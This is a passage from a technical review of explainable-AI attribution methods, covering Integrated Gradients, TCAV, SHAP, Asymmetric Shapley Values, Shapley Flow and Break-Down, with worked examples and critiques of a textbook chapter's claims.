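A gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, and it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. If the second input of the example neuron rises to 4, the weighted sum is −1, so the output is 0 and so is the gradient. Yet the output would be 3 if that input were 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

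IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the input (1, 4) and the baseline (1, 0), the gradient with respect to the second input is −1 along the first three quarters of the line and 0 after that. The attribution is 4 × (−0.75) = −3, which equals the change in the output from 3 to 0.

For the original input (1, 2), the gradient is (3, −1) along the whole line from either of two natural baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and −2, the same as the basic LRP rule. The baseline (1, 0) gives 0 and −2, because the first input equals its baseline value. Both results are correct, since the first explains why the output is 1 rather than 0 and the second explains why it is 1 rather than 3.

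The chapter presents two axioms as the foundation of Integrated Gradients. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution when changing a single input changes the prediction, as in the example with the input (1, 4). Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that always give equal outputs. The z⁺ rule violates implementation invariance. For example, the second input could pass through two neurons that copy it, with weights of 1 and −2 on the copies instead of the single weight −1. For the inputs 3 and 2, the output is still 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, but the z⁺ relevances change from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.4. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline still gives 3 and −2.

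The axioms do not determine which baseline to use, and Holzinger and colleagues rightly list this as a drawback. In the CLEVR-XAI test, a black baseline reduced the method's attribution mass on the target from 0.71 to 0.27. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a grey background can receive attribution when the baseline is black but hardly any when it is a similar grey.

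The chapter's other warnings concern the gradients and the path:

- The model must be differentiable, which rules out decision trees.
- The straight line may pass through inputs that cannot occur. For a yes-or-no variable such as "has defaulted before", it passes through 0.5.
- In deep networks, gradients can jump erratically between neighbouring points, which makes their average less reliable.

The chapter also calls the method efficient because it needs gradients at only "a few selected points". But Arras and colleagues used between 300 and 30,000 points per picture to keep the error below 1%. Analysts can check whether they have used enough points, since the attributions should sum to f(x) − f(x′).

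### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

A heatmap may show that a zebra's flank affected a network's prediction, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the shape mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes TCAV, a method that tests one concept at a time. To test for stripes, the analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then records the activations that both sets cause in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped photos.

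TCAV next takes a zebra photo, computes the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations, and takes the dot product of that gradient with the CAV. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If 80 of 100 zebra photos have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would still be 0.8 if stripes raised the zebra score slightly in 80 photos and lowered it sharply in the other 20.

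Any two sets of photos yield some direction, even if it means nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, the test rejected "dotted" for zebras even though it had a high score.

Holzinger and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the sensitivity differs from zero. A reader who compared the scores themselves with zero would accept almost any concept, because a score cannot be negative and a meaningless direction averages about 0.5. The chapter also calls the CAV a local explanation, although a CAV is defined for a concept and a layer, and only the sensitivity is specific to a single photo.

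To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They varied how often the captions were wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heatmaps instead, some made with Integrated Gradients, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

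A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV scores showed that, in mild cases, it gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to rely less on these aneurysms.

The chapter's list of drawbacks is sensible: collecting examples takes work, shallow networks may not have learned abstract concepts, and some concepts, such as "happiness", are hard to photograph.

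### Text and language models

The chapter's statement that TCAV is "not applicable to text" is too strong. The method needs examples of a concept, a layer's activations and a gradient, all of which can be obtained for a neural network that reads text. An analyst could collect polite sentences and random sentences instead of striped and random photos. Kim and colleagues tested only image networks, but they proposed trying sequences, audio and video next, and cited earlier work that had linked concepts to directions in numerical representations of words.

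LRP had already been applied to text when the chapter appeared. Holzinger and colleagues cite versions for older language networks and a new one for Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Transformers need their own rules because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, whereas the basic rule assumes fixed weights. Users must therefore choose a rule again, and they can't use CLEVR-XAI or the image tests of Zhang and colleagues to make that choice for a language model.

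### Explanations that depend on training

The two remaining methods require training a network with the explanation in mind. Hendricks and colleagues (2016) trained a sentence generator to justify an image classifier's decisions. A plain description such as "a bird on a branch" would fit hundreds of species, so they penalized the generator both for sentences that do not suit the image and the predicted class and for sentences that do not help to tell that class from others. Mentioning a red head and a black throat would lower the second penalty.

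Holzinger and colleagues assume that the features that distinguish a class are the ones the classifier used. This does not follow, because a classifier may have recognised the bird from the water behind it, while the generator learned to mention the red head to produce a good sentence. The generated sentences scored well on standard measures of text quality, but these do not test whether the sentences are faithful to the classifier. The chapter warns that only someone who knows the subject can judge the sentences, but even an ornithologist could confirm only that the bird has a red head, not that the classifier relied on it.

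X-NeSyL changes the classifier itself. Experts first draw up a knowledge graph that links parts of an object to classes, for example a type of arch to an architectural style. During training, SHAP measures how much each detected part influences the prediction, and the method turns these results into a second graph. Training penalizes the network wherever the two graphs differ. According to the chapter, this improved the explanations and sometimes performance.

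The chapter lists three drawbacks of X-NeSyL: expert knowledge is hard to gather, experts may contradict one another, and the graph constrains what the network can learn. The last is serious if the purpose is discovery, because the penalty discourages the network from using a valid clue that the experts have missed. X-NeSyL also can't explain a finished model, because it requires retraining, which produces a different model.

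## Dividing a prediction among its input variables

SHAP, Asymmetric Shapley Values (ASV), Break-Down and Shapley Flow all start from the gap between a prediction and a baseline, such as the 25 percentage points between the refused loan applicant's score and the average. They fill in the applicant's values one variable at a time and record how the expected prediction changes at each step. They differ in which orders of the variables they consider and in what they attribute the changes to.

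This is the only family of methods that Holzinger and colleagues compare side by side. Their diagram first shows a single order of four variables as a series of steps from the baseline to the prediction. It then shows three methods. SHAP treats every order as equally likely, ASV keeps only the orders that agree with a causal graph, and Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of such a graph. Break-Down has no separate panel, but the single order illustrates it well enough.

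### The Shapley formula and its cost

Each step relies on a value function, written e_S, which is the model's expected output when only the variables in the set S are known. With no variables known, it equals the baseline e_∅. With all of them known, it equals the prediction f(x\*). The chapter defines it as a conditional expectation:

e_S = E[f(x) | x_S = x\*_S]

This is the average output over all cases that share the explained input's values for the variables in S.

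How much a variable adds depends on what is already known, so SHAP averages over all orders. For p variables, the attribution of variable i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] · (e_{S∪{i}} − e_S)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

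- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two variables get equal attributions if adding either one to any set of other variables has the same effect on the value function.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the value function gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

All four axioms concern the value function, which can respond to a variable that the model itself does not use.

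The chapter describes the amount of computation required as a large drawback. Each variable can be known or unknown, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of known variables for a model with 20 variables, and more than a billion for one with 30. Fast algorithms exist for decision trees and additive models. For other models, analysts estimate the values from a sample of sets. One method for doing this, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but the chapter warns that it is slow. The results are also not sparse, because every variable that changes the prediction gets a non-zero attribution, however small. An explanation of a model with 100 variables can therefore contain 100 non-zero attributions.

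### A variable that the model does not use

Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no variables, x1 and x2, and outputs the first, so f = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between them.

Knowing either variable reveals the other, so under the chapter's definition the expected output rises to 1 once one is known. The first variable in the order gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. Each variable therefore averages 0.25 over the two orders, even though the model does not use x2.

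The alternative is to draw the missing variable independently of the known one. Knowing that x2 = 1 then gives no information about x1, and the expected output stays at 0.5. According to the chapter, for images and other non-tabular data, people often set the missing values to zero instead, which also changes the baseline.

| How to fill in missing variables | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | SHAP for x1 | SHAP for x2 |
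|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cases that match the known values | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently of the known values | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| With zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Holzinger and colleagues write that a protected attribute such as age or sex gets a SHAP value of zero if it does not directly affect the model's score. This is wrong under their own definition, which gives x2 a value of 0.25 even though it has no direct effect. They also write in the same entry that two variables with identical values get equal attributions. If both statements were true, x1 and x2 would each get zero, leaving the gap of 0.5 unexplained. In this example, the first statement holds for independent draws and the second for conditional ones.

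The chapter's warning about extrapolation has the same problem. The warning is that SHAP queries the model in regions with little data when variables depend on each other. This is true of independent draws, because they include the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur, but it is not true of conditional draws.

The confusion dates from SHAP's introduction. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that SHAP's inventors defined it with conditional expectations but approximated these with independent draws, which are easier to compute. A beginner who takes the definition from the chapter and the numbers from the software may be combining two different methods.

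### Choosing a value function

Independent draws suit questions about the model itself, such as which inputs it uses. Janzing and colleagues, who use the same two-variable example, argue that independent draws are correct, not just convenient. They reason that changing one input to a program by hand does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. They think researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately are making it worse.

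The drawback is that the explanation then depends on the model's output for impossible inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured this effect on artificial data with 20 variables. In 1% of the cases, the first five variables broke the pattern that the others followed, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation would give those five variables the five highest attributions. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations failed this test even with very little noise in the data, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional draws failed far less often.

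Independent draws can also hide discrimination. In the two-variable example, a bank could replace f = x1 with g = x2 without changing any decisions. The SHAP value of x1 would fall from 0.5 to 0, and if x1 were the applicant's sex, the model would look fair. Frye and colleagues did something similar with a neural network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further so that changing the entry for sex had little effect on the output. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the average SHAP value for sex dropped to zero with independent draws. With conditional draws, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

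Conditional draws suit questions about information, such as which variables help predict the outcome. In another test, Frye and colleagues explained a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten variables, and calculated how much accuracy each variable added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions.

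The drawback is that variables can get credit merely for being correlated with something that matters. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two variables, which had a correlation of 0.6 with each other. A Shapley-based measure of overall importance gave the other variable some importance too. A scientist using the measure to look for causes could easily mistake that variable for one, but an auditor looking for discrimination through proxy variables needs a method that picks up such correlations.

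Good conditional replacements are also hard to produce. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that rated the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one sample, replacing "plot" with "practice" in "plot is fun but brief" raised the probability of a negative rating from 0.03 to 0.51. Samples like this make "plot" appear to have counted against a negative rating.

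The chapter says that conditional versions of SHAP exist "for tree-based models only". But the paper by Frye and colleagues, which the chapter cites in its ASV entry, presents two versions for any kind of model. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing variables. The other trains a separate model to predict the explained model's output from incomplete inputs, and needed about a tenth as many queries. Both worked on neural networks. The paper also shows that results from Tree SHAP, the tree-based method the chapter refers to, roughly followed those from independent draws, so they are not true conditional values. Analysts can now compute conditional values in R and Python with *shapr* (2025).

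### Asymmetric Shapley Values

With conditional draws, the symmetry axiom forces x1 and x2 to share the credit equally even if one causes the other. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (ASV), Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) dropped that axiom and kept the other three. ASV averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, the only order left is x2 followed by x1, so x2 gets 0.5 and x1 gets 0. The credit goes to the variable where the difference originated, even though the model reads only x1.

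If x1 causes x2, the attributions are reversed. The user cannot tell from the data which causal direction is right, because x1 and x2 are equal in every case, and has to know it from another source. The chapter names a causal graph as the method's main requirement and suggests fields where such knowledge exists, such as signalling pathways in biology.

A complete graph isn't necessary, however. For the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight variables, which allows one in every 495 possible orders. Sex had a fairly small SHAP value but the largest ASV, because it helps to predict later variables such as marital status and occupation.

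The chapter recommends ASV for fairness analysis because it captures a protected attribute's indirect effect through other variables. ASV does this only with the conditional value function, which the original paper assumes. With independent draws, x2 would get zero even when it came first.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the symmetry axiom and changes the value function instead. The new value function is the model's expected output if someone set a variable to a given value in the real world. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and each variable gets 0.25. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 has no effect on x1, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. The *shapr* package offers both methods. For causal Shapley values, users must also specify which groups of variables have a hidden common cause.

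### Shapley Flow

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph. In the two-variable example, one arrow runs from x2 to x1, and each variable also has an arrow to the output because the model receives both. The method compares the input with a single reference case instead of an average. With the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Shapley Flow assigns this whole difference to the path from x2 through x1 to the output, and none to the direct arrow from x2 to the output.

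This result shows both that the difference began with x2 and that the model used x1. For the replacement model g = x2, the whole difference would pass along the direct arrow instead. An auditor could therefore distinguish a model that uses sex directly from one that uses a stand-in for it.

One can also turn the credit on the arrows back into attributions for variables by cutting the graph in two and adding up the credit that crosses the cut. A cut just before the output gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, while a cut right after x2 gives x2 the full 1. The second cut corresponds to ASV, except that the difference is measured from the reference case instead of the average.

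Holzinger and colleagues name three limits of the method. It needs a directed causal graph, its result is readable only for a small number of variables, and that result depends on the reference case. With ten variables that each influence all the later ones, the graph has 55 arrows, including those to the output. As with the baseline in Integrated Gradients, a poor reference can make the explanation useless. If the reference in the example were (1, 1), every arrow would get zero.

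### Break-Down

The effect of one variable can depend on the value of another, and averaging over the orders in which variables become known hides this dependence. Suppose the model is f = x1 · x2, where the two variables are independent and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input (1, 1), the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 when one variable becomes known, and to 1 when both are known. Whichever variable comes first gets 0.25, and the other gets 0.5. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each variable 0.375.

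Break-Down compares different orders to find such interactions. It then bases the final attributions on a single order, which it chooses using a greedy rule of thumb that picks one variable at a time without checking every order.

The chapter criticizes SHAP because additive explanations can create the false impression that the model itself is additive. Break-Down's final result can create the same impression, since it is also a sum (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1). It also gives one variable twice as much credit as the other, even though they play identical roles in the model. Someone who saw only the final chart would conclude that one variable mattered more, and would have to look at the other order to discover the interaction.

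### The dispute over SHAP's value function

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) raise an objection that has nothing to do with correlated variables. In their examples, the variables are independent and all values are equally likely, so conditional and independent draws give the same results. One of their models has these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
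| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x2, yet SHAP gives 0 to x1 and 0.25 to x2. If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.25, from the baseline of 0.75 to 1, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.5 to 1.25, and x1 then lowers it by 0.25 to 1. SHAP averages each variable's contributions over the two orders, so those of x1 cancel out and x2 gets 0.25. Comparing the input with a reference case does not solve the problem. With the reference (0, 0), x1 still gets less than x2 (0.5 compared with 1).

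Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. They propose a value function that equals 1 if the known variables guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this value function, Shapley's formula gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the same three researchers extend the objection to models with continuous outputs and call for reassessing the main conclusions other studies have drawn from SHAP. They also compare, on eleven datasets, the variables that the two value functions ranked highest. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers.

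Their arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a variable with a SHAP value of zero can still be important. But SHAP values do describe how the expected output moved from 0.75 to 1, which is different from identifying what guarantees the prediction. The proposed scores are never negative, so unlike SHAP values, they could not show a loan applicant that her income counted in her favour and her debts against her. For numerical outputs, someone also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same. The low agreement on some datasets confirms that the two value functions measure different things, but it does not show that the new one serves users better.

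### How the encoding changes the ranking

SHAP rankings can change even if the model and the value function stay the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained an income prediction for one person in US census data, and age ranked first. They then divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each exact age with the median of its band. With the same model, age fell to fifth place. They argue that an exact age such as 30 may be unusual in a dataset, whereas a broad band such as "under 50" is typical and so has less effect on the expected output.

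When the researchers trained new models on ages grouped into bands, the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places for some people. Rankings can have that many places because the researchers split variables such as race into a separate column for each category.

A company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected attribute. Hwang and colleagues used a search algorithm to find age bands that made age look unimportant, and at least 88% of the resulting explanations still matched the model's original decisions. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, with a match of 98%. An auditor who receives only the prepared data has little chance of noticing, so Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how the company prepared the data.
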